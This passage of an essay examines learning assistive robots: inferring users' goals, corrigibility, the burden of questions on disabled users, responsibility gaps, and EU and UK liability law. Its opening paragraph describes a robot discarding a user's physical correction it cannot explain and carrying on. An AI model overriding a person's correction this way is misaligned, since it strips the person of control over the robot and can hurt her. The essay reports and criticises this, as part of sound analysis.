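Low confidence also leaves open what the robot should do next. When a person and a robot are working together, Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot stop and ask. When the robot is doing a task close to someone, they suggest that it may discard corrections it cannot explain and carry on. That makes sense if the person bumped the arm by accident. But if she pushed it away because it was pressing on a sore shoulder, and soreness is not on the robot's list, the robot overrides her instead of deferring to her when it discards the correction.

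### Goals that nobody listed in advance

Some newer systems add goals to the list as they go. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat shared autonomy as a **particle filter**, a method that keeps a changing set of guesses and weights each one by how well it fits the evidence. A language model proposes goals, such as "open the oven", from a description of the scene. The robot compares the user's joystick movements with the movements it would make for each goal. Once the oven is open, the model proposes new goals that make sense at that point.

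The robot starts with the user in full control. It helps only when its confidence in one guess about the user's goal passes 80 percent, and then it supplies a tenth of the movement. The user alone opens and closes the gripper. The robot's confidence in any guess cannot exceed 95 percent. If the joystick points away from the movement for every goal on the list, the robot gives full control back to the user.

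Twelve volunteers from a university campus tested it on a real robot arm, and eleven preferred it to the three alternatives, including the joystick alone. On tasks the robot had no prepared skills for, its success rate reached 100 percent by the third attempt, compared with roughly 67 percent for a system based on π0.5 that received the user's goal in words. The tasks took about as long as with the joystick alone, but users spent less of that time steering.

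This is a better form of deference than the off-switch calculation, because the robot doesn't need to have imagined the harmful case to leave her in charge. But it can still fail when she wants something unusual. The language model keeps proposing goals until the estimated chance of a new one is at most 5 percent, and the program drops any goal proposed only once. This checks how many of the goals the model could propose have been covered, and hers may not be among them. If what she wants lies in roughly the same direction as something more common, the joystick will not point away from every goal, and the robot may help with the wrong one. The method also relies on her being able to steer, which is harder for the people who need the most help.

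### When the right answer is on the list

A person may be unable to correct the robot even if the list is complete and she makes no mistakes. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with toy blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot adds another. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

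Suppose the robot starts out 25 percent sure that she wants the wide shape. She does want it, so she puts her block at the side. The robot reasons that someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly do this, while someone who wanted the tall one would do it half the time. Bayes' rule gives

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have put its own at the side, which would also have completed the tall shape. Whenever the robot initially assigns the wide shape a probability below one-third, no move she makes will get the wide shape built.

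The robot can fix this by assuming that the person chooses her move partly as a message. If she wanted the tall shape, she could put her block on top, which fits only that shape. So when she puts it at the side, the robot is certain after that one move that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed before. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has an action that fits only that goal and the person loses nothing by taking it.

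An earlier paper, *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019), warned against robots that expect to be taught. It proves that in any game with shared rewards, the pair does better when the person teaches and the robot takes her actions literally than when the person simply does the task and the robot looks for messages in her actions. The blocks example illustrates both sides of the disagreement. Suppose the robot's 25 percent is accurate, so one person in four wants the wide shape.

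| Share of games that end with the right shape | Robot reads moves literally | Robot reads moves as messages |
|---|---|---|
| Person just gets on with the task | 75% | 62.5% |
| Person chooses moves as messages | 75% | 100% |

A robot that wrongly expects messages does worst. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac answer that it still gives people more control because it responds more to what they do. The table supports them, since the literal robot's 75 percent consists entirely of people who wanted the tall shape. People who want the less common shape never get it from the literal robot but always get it from the other one.

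So far, their result is supported only by proofs and calculations for the block problem, not by trials with people. In a kitchen, the action that would show what a person wants will often take effort. Reaching for the high shelf would be a clear sign that the woman wants the glass, but she needs a robot because reaching is hard for her.

### What the questions cost

Asking her in words takes less effort from her than making her reach, and researchers are getting better at choosing what to ask. The method in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets a robot identify the features that a person's demonstrations taught poorly and ask about them. Such a robot could notice that the plastic cup had always been on the low shelf, ask whether the plastic or the shelf mattered, and so avoid serving water in the cat's bowl. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) examines how best to resolve such gaps. Both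 rely on a list of candidate features, so the robot can't ask about the cat if nothing on the list concerns it.

Questions also tire people, some much more than others. The ten disabled adults in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* watched videos of the robot and compared its settings two at a time. They compared about 41 of the 153 possible pairs before the researchers ended the session at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Describing their likes and dislikes in their own words took about six minutes and was far less work.

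Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, programmed a feeding robot to ask a person how to pick up a piece of food only if the possible gain from the answer outweighs the predicted effort for that person. They had first measured how much effort a robot's questions required of 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who simulated such limitations, and 89 other people. In a study with 19 people, one of whom had multiple sclerosis, the robot succeeded 26 percent more often than one that never asked and added 47 percent less to participants' workload than one that always asked.

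Their simulations are less encouraging for people who tire easily. A robot that never asked had an average success rate of 0.29, and one that always asked had 0.73. The selective robot reached 0.67 when it used the effort estimates from people without limitations. With the estimates from the people with limitations and the therapists, it asked less to spare these users effort and reached only 0.34, little better than the robot that never asked.

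Tiredness changes the bedside table calculation because each question takes the woman more effort and her answers get worse. Suppose answering takes 1 unit of effort. In the morning, when she errs one time in five, asking is worth 4.4 − 1 = 3.4, well above the 1 from clearing the table without asking. By evening she errs two times in five, and asking is worth 1.8 − 1 = 0.8, so the robot does slightly better by not asking. If she gets so tired that she says yes to everything, her answer no longer stops the robot when clearing the table would do harm, and asking is worth the same as clearing the table without asking, minus the effort of saying yes.

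## Whether anyone is morally responsible for an unforeseen action

Suppose the woman is half asleep when the robot brings her water in the cat's bowl. She drinks it and catches an infection that puts her in hospital for three days. Nobody wanted or expected this, and every part of the robot worked. Her family will ask whose fault it was, which could mean any of four things:

- *Who caused it?* Several people did. An engineer gave the robot only two features to learn from, the woman kept taking cups from the low shelf, and her sister put the bowl there.
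- *Who is to blame?* Blame involves attitudes such as resentment, and on the usual view a person deserves it only if she was at fault.
- *Who is answerable?* This is whoever owes the family an explanation and has to give one if they ask.
- *Who owes compensation?* A duty to pay can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, and the law mostly settles who that is.

A person can help to cause something without being accountable for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026), a survey of what different disciplines mean by accountability, repeats an example about a bus passenger who leaves the seat between two strangers empty. The strangers get talking and later marry. The passenger helped to cause the marriage, but nobody would demand an explanation for it. By contrast, a company's new director may owe a family an explanation of something that happened before she arrived,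 even though she did not cause it.

### Matthias's argument

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that learning machines can do harm for which nobody is justly responsible. One example is an imaginary, more advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robotic pet. It adjusts its gait to perform better, finds that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. The argument goes roughly like this:

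1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. The people who make or operate a machine that keeps learning in use can't predict what it will do, and don't have enough control over it.
3. So they aren't responsible for the harm it does as a result of what it has learned.

Hardly anyone thinks the robotic pet itself deserves blame, so no one is left to blame. This is a **responsibility gap**, a case in which it seems someone should be blamed for a harm but no one meets the conditions for blame.

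Ordinary products don't have this problem, according to Matthias, because the manufacturer passes control to the owner through an operating manual that describes what the product will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Nobody can write such a manual for a machine whose behaviour depends on what it encounters after the sale. Matthias adds that if the machine learns by trial and error, errors are "unavoidable features", because it has to make them to improve.

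Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Knowledge and control are conditions for blame, but people can owe an explanation or money even when they lacked knowledge or control. The argument, even if sound, therefore shows only that there may be nobody to blame.

### Giving up control on purpose

A drunk driver who hits a child has little control at that moment and may hardly know what he is doing. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink and then to drive. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) uses this standard example to explain **tracing**, which means following responsibility for a harm back to an earlier choice to give up control or knowledge. Careless ignorance doesn't excuse people either. So Matthias's condition should require that the person had knowledge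 and control, *or is responsible for lacking them*.

Designers of learning robots do choose to give up control. They decide whether the robot keeps learning after it is sold, what it may pick up and when it has to ask. But building a robot to bring drinks to people who can't reach them is useful, whereas the drunk driver had already done something wrong by the time he started the engine. After tracing a robot's action back to a designer's decision, we still have to judge whether that decision was a bad one.

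Matthias replies that we can't do without learning machines. For example, a fixed program can't run 16 lifts well in a 90-floor building where the traffic keeps changing. This argument is less convincing for a kitchen robot. A robot that fetched only what the woman asked for wouldn't need a model of her tastes, and the feeding robot Obi already works without one. Asking has drawbacks, especially for people who tire easily, so a designer might have good reasons to prefer inference, but she did have an alternative.

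### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Matthias is largely right that nobody can predict particular actions. Bellot and colleagues proved that even an observer with a perfect record of a system's behaviour often can't rule out any of its possible decisions in new conditions. Santoro, Marino and Tamburrini (2008), in *Learning robots interacting with humans*, trace the difficulty to learning itself. A robot can learn from experience only by relying on background hypotheses about the world, and because these are conjectures, there are limits to how well anyone can predict or control the robot.

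The main objection to Matthias is that a designer may foresee the *kind* of harm without foreseeing the particular instance. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a busy street can't say whom they will hit, but nobody would accept that as an excuse. Similarly, suppose a manufacturer sells 10,000 robots, and tests suggest that each year one in 2,000 will bring its user something that makes her ill. The manufacturer can expect about five illnesses a year without knowing which users will fall ill.

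Matthias argues that statistics of this sort don't settle the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against errors. But blame requires only that the person had good reason to take a precaution and didn't. Matthias comes close to accepting this in a note, where he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts if the manual fails to warn of the dangers. Porter goes further and counts any harm within a system's known error rate as foreseen, even though nobody wanted it.

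Whether a designer could have foreseen a kind of mistake depends a lot on how we describe it. "The robot will make some mistake" is true of every robot and gives the designer nothing to act on. "The robot will serve water in the cat's bowl" is too specific for anyone to have thought of. A description between these two is "A robot that has watched one person in one kitchen may infer that the person wants whatever is on a certain shelf, when they want the cup, and then fetch the wrong thing from that shelf."

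A competent designer could have foreseen that, because it is another case of causal confusion, and Tien and colleagues published simulated examples of this in 2022, including the spoon that went behind the head. The designer could also have guarded against it by testing the robot with the shelves rearranged, having it ask whether the plastic or the shelf mattered, or letting it pour water only into containers that the woman had approved. If the designer did none of these, she was negligent, and there is no responsibility gap.

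The background hypotheses that Santoro and co-authors describe support the same conclusion. They limit prediction, but a designer can write down many of the ones she has built in, such as "this person can reach both shelves equally easily", and so list places where the robot could go wrong. That assumption should have worried the designer of a robot meant for people who have trouble reaching things.

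Porter describes a harder case, in which Tom lives in a good care home that uses robots to help residents stand up. The developers worked with gerontologists and physical therapists, and the robots adjust their pressure and speed to each person's preferences. One day Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside. For no discernible reason, the combination makes the robot pull too hard and too fast, wrenching his shoulders and wrists.

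The developers could have foreseen that odd signals and background noise might confuse a robot, but no test could cover every combination of the two. Some precautions work even when developers can't predict the cause. A hard limit on force protects Tom whatever the robot has inferred about him, so developers who left it out would look negligent. But if they did set a limit, therapists had good reason to think it safe, and Tom's shoulders were weaker than anyone knew, then the only precaution left was not to sell the robot.

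Unforeseen actions do leave a gap in moral responsibility, at least for blame. In *From NAO to Super Pepper*, Kropf (2026) discusses three hypothetical cases involving care robots, called "careful programmer", "unlucky nurse" and "robot mistake". Kropf argues that current robots lack the control, knowledge and intention that moral responsibility requires, but that holding the people responsible in such cases burdens them.

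What counts as foreseeable also changes. Once a family reports the first incident with a cat's bowl, every manufacturer that hears of it has been warned, so a second such incident will be much harder to excuse.

### The woman supplied the evidence

Matthias says that the programmer of a learning machine hands part of the control to the machine's environment. A lift's environment is a building full of people, but the cup robot's is mostly one woman. If control has passed to the environment, perhaps some of the responsibility for what the robot did has passed to her.

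This isn't a silly idea. If she had taken cups from both shelves, the robot would have learned something different. She agreed to have it in her home, and she benefits when it learns. If a guest had drunk from the bowl instead, they might have seen the robot as partly hers because it was trained on her habits, much as a badly trained dog is its owner's.

But a dog's owner knows that she is training it. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes **customisation**, in which the user sets the robot's behaviour, from **personalisation**, in which the robot infers what the user is like and adjusts itself. It notes that customisation makes people responsible for configuring the robot. If the woman had typed in "always use the low shelf", she would have set the rule herself and might share the blame if it was a bad one. But she typed in nothing. She was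 getting herself a drink and did not mean to teach the robot anything.

Even someone who deliberately teaches a robot isn't responsible for everything it learns. The woman in Jonnavittula and Losey's coffee example is responsible for the lesson she meant to give, but not for the robot's learning to spill.

She also couldn't see what the robot had learned, because "low shelf: 2.2" was a number inside a program. Andriella and colleagues point out that people typically agree to sensors, such as cameras and microphones, without knowing what the robot will infer from them. In experiments, researchers often withhold this on purpose so that participants don't change their behaviour. The woman could have corrected the robot's mistake by sometimes taking a cup from the high shelf, but she had no reason to because she didn't know about the mistake.

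The strongest reason not to hold her partly responsible for the error is her lack of options. She used the low shelf because she couldn't easily reach the high one from her wheelchair, and blaming her for that would make her disability a fault. The designer decided to treat her choices as preferences.

So she helped to cause what the robot did, but she didn't share moral responsibility for it. She might share it if the robot plainly told her what it had inferred, correcting it took little effort, and she knowingly left a dangerous rule in place, especially if the danger was to someone else. Her silence alone wouldn't be enough, since she may just be tired. A manufacturer that treated every unanswered question as consent would shift blame onto the customers least able to refuse it.

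### Blame and the nearest person

People may blame her anyway, or her sister, or a care worker who happened to be in the room. There are many designers, they are far away, and they made the important decisions years ago.

*A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2023) begins with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car hit in 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle. Prosecutors eventually charged Rafaela Vasquez, who had been behind the wheel streaming a television show, with negligent homicide. Vasquez was hardly an innocent bystander, but the charge doesn't explain why the car failed to stop. An obvious fault by the operator can end an inquiry before anyone looks for earlier, less obvious ones.

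The sister is a clearer case of misplaced blame. Tidying a cupboard isn't careless unless someone has told her that the robot relies on where things are shelved. Yet her tidying is the last human action before the robot picks up the bowl.

Having someone approve the robot's actions may only add another person to blame. Porter notes that people in this position can't always intervene effectively or examine a system's output in detail, and may end up as a rubber stamp. If a care worker has to approve two hundred actions a shift, we can infer little from her approval about whether she could have stopped any one of them.

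### Delegating to a machine

Porter accepts that for some unforeseen harms nobody had the usual knowledge or control, but denies that this creates a responsibility gap. Porter argues that people who put an autonomous system to work are delegating to it, just as a manager delegates the arrangements for a meeting. A manager who has delegated a decision no longer makes it herself, so losing some control is part of delegating and doesn't remove her responsibility.

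Starting something isn't enough to make a person responsible for all its results. If someone organises a cricket match and the ball knocks out a fielder, we don't normally hold the organiser responsible. In delegation, the robot also takes a person's place in a task that calls for judgement, and does so with other people's authority. Porter concludes that the results are attributable to those who delegated, as though they had acted themselves. Those who delegated include whoever puts the robot to work, the regulators who approve it and the developers who set its limits.

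Calling an action attributable to the people who delegated the task means only that it is fair to judge them morally for it, and they may turn out not to be blameworthy. Under Porter's separate and rather strict test for blame, they are blameworthy if they were negligent, if they weighed the risks without considering moral values, or if the robot's purpose didn't justify exposing anyone to the risk. Under the last condition, a company could test its robot thoroughly and still be to blame for putting frail residents at risk to save a few minutes of staff time.

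This argument deals with Tom's injury better than a search for someone who should have predicted the lawnmower, but it works less well for users. In another of Porter's examples, Jacinta is travelling in her self-driving car when it hits a child. She counts as one of the people who delegated, and by the same reasoning so would the woman in the wheelchair. Porter assumes that everyone involved decided voluntarily, but concedes that this may be optimistic, since some people would face severe consequences if they refused such systems. The woman is in that position, because she would otherwise wait hours for a drink. Even if we exclude her, the argument still applies to the developers and regulators.

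### Accepting responsibility in advance

If nobody qualifies for responsibility, perhaps somebody could volunteer. Champagne and Tonkens propose that before anyone activates an autonomous robot, a person should publicly accept responsibility for whatever it goes on to do. They call this a "blank check". They first suggested it for military robots, with a person of high military or political standing as the volunteer, and now extend it to all autonomous robots. They compare it with four alternatives. One, which they call pretense, is to treat the robot as if it cared about disapproval and punishment, and they dismiss it as a non-starter. The other three, like the blank check, make a person answer for the harm:

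| | Before the harm | After the harm |
|---|---|---|
| The person offers to answer for it | Blank check | Martyr |
| Other people make her answer for it | Framing | Scapegoat |

Champagne and Tonkens think the blank check is the fairest of these because the person agrees to it before she knows how things will turn out. It should also deter recklessness, since someone who expects punishment will think harder before switching the robot on.

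The philosopher Maximilian Kiener agrees that people can take on responsibility by declaring that they do, but denies that they can take on blame this way. Champagne and Tonkens quote him as writing that "if there is to be genuine blame, there must be fault too". They reply that an indirect fault is enough if the person has accepted it. By vouching for the robot, the person made the harm possible, because the robot wouldn't have acted at all otherwise.

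Kiener's argument is stronger. Making the harm possible isn't enough to deserve blame, since the electrician who wired the kitchen did that too, and agreeing beforehand to take the blame doesn't turn a sensible decision into a bad one. If an executive vouches for the robot without reading the test results, she is at fault for that, and we can blame her whether or not she agreed to take the blame. If she reads everything and judges reasonably, resentment seems out of place, but she still owes the family the explanation she promised them. The proposal therefore works well for deciding who is answerable, because people can take on a duty to explain by promising to.

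It also matters who signs the blank check. Champagne and Tonkens stress that nobody has to, because a person can always decide not to activate the robot. That is true of a manufacturer. But if the manufacturer put the blank check into the terms that every user has to accept during set-up, the woman would be answering for a robot that she can't inspect and can't easily do without, which is closer to being framed than to making a free promise.

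### Is there a gap at all?

Some writers think the problem rests on a mistake about machines. An article on the blog of the Frankfurt School, a German business school, distinguishes strong autonomy, which includes choosing one's own objectives, from weak autonomy, which is the ability to choose only the means. If Smith hires Jones to service a car and Jones doesn't do it, Jones is responsible for a fault that goes unnoticed. The article argues that a machine with weak autonomy can't take responsibility from people the way Jones takes it from Smith, because the machine's objectives come from outside.

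The cup robot is an awkward case because nobody gave it the objective of fetching things from the low shelf. But it didn't choose that objective in the way that Jones might choose to go home early. It estimated the objective using a method its designers had given it, so they can't say that the robot is responsible instead of them. This doesn't quite answer Matthias, however, because a designer can be blameless even if the blame hasn't passed to anyone else.

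Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call the concept of a responsibility gap incoherent and misguided, and say it distracts from control gaps, which are roughly cases where there is less control than there should be. For the cup robot, we would ask what it should have been able to check before choosing a container, and who should have made sure that it could. These are better questions for anyone designing the next robot, but the family also wants to know who is responsible for what their robot did.

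One could also argue that there is too much responsibility rather than too little, since the engineer, the manufacturer, the seller and the regulator all contributed. This seems right about answerability, because each of them can owe the family an explanation. It is less convincing about blame, because if all four acted reasonably, none of them is at fault just because they all contributed.

The remaining candidate is the robot itself. Kropf thinks that superintelligent care robots might one day fill responsibility gaps themselves. University of Graz's *Kropf, Spöck und Werner* (2026) reports an argument that present care robots are suitable targets of "thin blame", which doesn't imply that they are moral agents. People may well find it natural to blame a machine in something like this way, but the family would still need a person to explain why the robot had been able to go wrong so easily.

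Some harms are nobody's fault. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, we don't blame anyone, and society bears the loss. Tom's injury may also be nobody's fault. But the robot, unlike the sandstorm, was there because other people had decided that the risk to Tom was acceptable, and he can ask them to justify that decision.

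### What an answer requires

They can answer only if somebody has kept the right records. Cranefield and Oren are interested in software agents that can give an account of their own conduct, and they describe the **trace** that such an agent should keep for each task. For the cat's bowl, it might look like this:

| What the trace includes | Entry for that morning |
|---|---|
| The relevant state of the world | Plastic cup and glass on the high shelf, steel bowl on the low shelf |
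| The options considered | Bowl 2.2, plastic cup 0, glass 0 |
| The choice and the reason for it | Bowl, because it had the highest score |
| The observed result | Bowl delivered at 7.40, user drank from it |

An investigator could see at once that the robot hadn't mistaken the bowl for a cup, but not why it gave 2.2 to the low shelf. To explain that, she would need the original ten observations, the assumption that both shelves were equally easy to reach, and the fact that a reward function about plastic had fitted just as well. Cranefield and Oren treat an agent's general method of making decisions as separate from its trace. The two are harder to separate in a robot that keeps learning, because its reward function may change from week to week. The investigator would therefore need a stored copy of the one it was using that morning.

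A file full of numbers isn't an explanation either. Cranefield and Oren think it highly unlikely that a person could analyse a complete trace, and suggest a focused summary followed by questions. Some of these would be "what if" questions, such as what the robot would have brought if the bowl had been on the high shelf. The plastic cup and the glass would then have tied with the bowl at 0, and the family would have learned a good deal from that. Judgement should come only after the explanation, and an inquiry can order changes even if it finds nobody at fault, which suits the case of the careful designer.

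The changes can also cause new problems. In a fictional earthquake rescue that Cranefield and Oren describe, an operator responds to one delay by postponing the drones' maintenance so that they can make more maps. A few days later, several drones stop working, and a second inquiry finds that the operator hadn't consulted a technician.

Some of the questions can't be answered from a trace. *Should Care Robots Answer?* (Kropf) divides answerability into a subjective dimension, which covers the actor's reasons and justifications, and an objective one, which covers how comprehensible the action is. A good trace helps with the objective dimension. But only the designers can say why they gave the robot no way to tell a cup from a pet's bowl, so the record should start with their decisions. If it starts on the morning the sister tidied up, it will make her seem responsible.

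The family also needs to know whom to ask. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a robot that runs memory exercises for older people. Developers, clinicians and caregivers explicitly divide the responsibilities and keep logs of what the robot does, and therapists periodically inspect its model of each person. But when responsibility is divided, everyone can point to somebody else. Cranefield and Oren mention a common management tool that addresses this problem by making exactly one person accountable for an activity, even when several people share the work. A manufacturer could divide the responsibilities, make one person accountable, and print that person's name on the robot so the family can find it.

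It would be better still to catch the mistake before anyone drinks from the bowl. Andriella and colleagues want robots to show people what they have inferred, as well as what data they have collected, and to let people pause, change or reset the behaviour. If the robot had told the woman "You like things from the low shelf", she could have corrected it in a few seconds. The robot was unlikely to discover the error by itself, because it had been bringing her the right cup for months and was doing well by its own measures.

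Recording every drink and every hesitation at the cupboard produces an intimate log, and Andriella and colleagues think that people should be able to delete such data. If the woman deletes hers, she may destroy the only evidence of why the robot harmed her. She could keep the log at home and release it only after an accident, but her sister and her guests would be in it too, and they may never have agreed to that.

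A robot that runs on a general model, with no reward function to inspect, could not produce this kind of record. Its manufacturer might truthfully say that it could not have foreseen what happened with the bowl and cannot explain it now. But the manufacturer already knew that it could not foresee or explain such actions when it decided to sell the robot to people who can't reach their own cupboards, and it can be asked to explain that decision.

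## Who is liable in law

Courts can order someone to pay for an injury that was nobody's fault, so the law can deal with part of a responsibility gap. Suppose the cup robot has another accident. When the woman bought it, it held a glass until it sensed her taking the weight. She tends to take glasses with a quick tug, and over four months the robot inferred that she wanted a faster handover. It now lets go as her hand comes close. One evening her hand stops short, the glass breaks on the arm of her wheelchair, and a shard cuts a tendon in her wrist.

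She needs an operation and misses two months of work. Every part of the robot worked, and nobody at the manufacturer expected it to let go early.

### Proving that someone was careless

Under **fault liability**, which English-speaking countries call negligence, an injured person has to prove that someone else or a company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury.

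Employers often have to pay for harm that their employees do at work, but the person harmed by the robot can't use that rule by treating the robot as an employee. HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice backs, thinks the rule doesn't apply to AI because AI has no legal personality. But if a care worker had used the robot carelessly on the job, their employer could be liable.

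Her strongest claim is against the manufacturer. She would argue that a careful company would have made the gripper stay closed until its sensors detected that the weight had gone, whatever the robot had learned about her. In Britain, it would be a weak defence for the manufacturer to say that nobody could have predicted this particular accident. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable even though nobody could have foreseen the explosion, because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. It is just as foreseeable that a glass will be broken if a robot is left to learn when to let go.

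Her main difficulty is proving what the company knew and tested, because the company has most of the documents. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce considers English common law flexible enough to deal with harm from AI, because judges can extend existing rules by analogy. That flexibility helps with new legal questions, but it doesn't help her find out what happened in the company's laboratory. She also gets no compensation if the company took every reasonable precaution.

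### Why learning strains the idea of a defect

**Strict liability** is a duty to compensate that doesn't depend on fault. In a product claim, the injured person has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer can't avoid liability by showing that it was careful.

The usual argument for strict liability is that a manufacturer can spread the loss across its customers. Suppose 10,000 robots cause five injuries a year, each costing 20,000 euros. The manufacturer could cover this by charging an extra 10 euros a year per robot, whereas a user who had to pay 20,000 euros alone might never recover financially.

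Manufacturers don't have to pay for every injury their products cause. In European and British law, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A kitchen knife that cuts someone usually isn't defective, because people expect it to be sharp.

Courts developed this test for products that stay much the same after they leave the factory. An expert can compare a cracked bottle with sound ones from the same batch. The woman's robot was identical to the others in its batch when new, but another sold the same day may still wait for its user to take the weight. Her robot's designers also built it to change its behaviour.

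Timing causes more trouble, because under the European rules of 1985 and the British Act based on them, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that the defect didn't exist when it supplied the product. The gripper didn't let go too early at that point, so the result may depend on how the court describes the defect. The court could say the defect is that the gripper lets go too early, which developed in the woman's home, or that nothing stops the robot from learning to do so, which was already true in the factory. The second description fits better, because the manufacturer chose what the robot could learn. But the court has to be willing to call a missing limit a defect, even though the robot worked safely for months.

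### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules and deals with learning directly. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that manufacturers place on the market after 8 December 2026. Robots already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules. The original text read "after 9 December", which would have left products placed on the market that day under neither set of rules, but a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

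Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and a company that develops an AI system counts as a manufacturer. If another company supplied the model that controls the gripper and the model was defective, the woman could claim the full amount from either company. Free and open-source software is exempt when its developers supply it outside a commercial activity, but a manufacturer that builds it into a robot is liable for the software's defects.

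Under European Union law, courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. The reason, given in a recital (an introductory paragraph that guides the reading of the binding articles), is that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

The binding articles are narrower than that sentence, which, read alone, seems to make the manufacturer liable whenever a robot does something unexpected and hurts someone. They list learning as one circumstance among several and still require the woman to prove a defect. She has a strong case even so, because courts must also consider the needs of the people a product is meant for, and someone who buys a robot because she has trouble reaching may well be slow to close her hand around a glass. A warning in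 the manual wouldn't protect the manufacturer from liability, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

### Getting the evidence

If the woman presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can require the evidence to be presented in a form that people can understand, and the manufacturer may have to compile what it has into new documents. The manufacturer can't refuse just because the evidence contains trade secrets, although the court can restrict who sees them. The manufacturer can also ask for evidence that the woman holds, which might include the robot's log of her daily life at home.

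Such records are as useful in court as they are for explaining an accident to a family. In this case they would show the robot releasing glasses a little earlier each week.

If the evidence is still incomplete, the court can presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove. It must presume that the robot was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as ordered.
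- The robot breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. A legally required logging system that is missing counts as a breach.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury during ordinary use.
- Proving the defect would be excessively difficult, for instance because of technical complexity, and she shows that a defect is likely.

The Directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A robot that drops a glass on its user looks similar, although the manufacturer could object that the gripper opened exactly when it was programmed to. The robot that brought water in the cat's bowl would be a harder case, since it delivered the water smoothly and only chose the wrong container.

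The rule about excessive difficulty suits learning robots best. The recitals list machine learning as a source of complexity, and under them a claimant shouldn't have to explain how the system works or why that makes her case hard to prove. She might show that the robot waited in the spring and no longer waits in the autumn. The court can presume a defect or a causal link under this rule, and the manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

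### Does it help that nobody could have known?

The manufacturer can still argue that the defect arose after the sale, but this defence fails if software within its control caused the defect. A company that can send updates to its robots keeps that control. The recitals expressly include defects that come from machine-learning algorithms, so the manufacturer has little protection even though the robot learned to let go early while in the woman's own kitchen.

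Another defence, the **development risk defence**, comes closer to unforeseeability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is not a defence.

The limits on prediction that Bellot and colleagues describe would be a weak defence for a manufacturer, because they apply to someone who can only watch, and a manufacturer can run tests. The company also has to show that nobody could have discovered the *defect*, which is much harder than showing that nobody could have predicted the accident. A test with a slow hand would have revealed this defect.

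The defence may be stronger in a case like Tom's, if the care robot had a sound limit on force and no known test could have revealed what made it pull too hard. Tom might then have to bear the loss, unless his country has removed the defence. The Directive lets states do this by keeping existing measures or by introducing new ones for specific types of product.

A court can reduce the woman's compensation if she was at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install a safety update. But taking glasses with a quick tug is not careless. A third person's actions, such as a sister's tidying, don't reduce the manufacturer's liability to her. The manufacturer also can't use its terms of use to make her responsible for whatever the robot learns.

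The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of property or data. If a robot misreads a user's preferences and leaves her sitting alone on the balcony every evening, she has no claim under it. A privacy breach alone gives her no claim under the Directive either, though she may have one under data protection law.

### Safety rules for machines that change themselves

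Liability comes after an injury. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets requirements that manufacturers must meet before they sell a machine. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour", and several of its requirements could have prevented the woman's accident:

- The manufacturer must assess hazards that it can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve.
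- The control system must prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes that the machine makes while learning.
- The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.
- No object that the machine is holding may fall.

If the Regulation covers her robot, a breach of one of these rules would let her use the presumption of defect. The Regulation excludes some household appliances and may not cover the robot, so the same arm could face stricter requirements in a care home than in her kitchen.

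The Regulation also requires certain self-evolving machines to record data about safety-related decisions, but this requirement does little to help an injured person. Manufacturers have to keep the data for only one year, while she has three years to bring a claim. They keep it solely to show the authorities that the machine complies. The requirement covers only software that performs a safety function, so it might not cover the robot's inference that she wanted her glass sooner.

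According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law in force since July 2026 exempts machinery from the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

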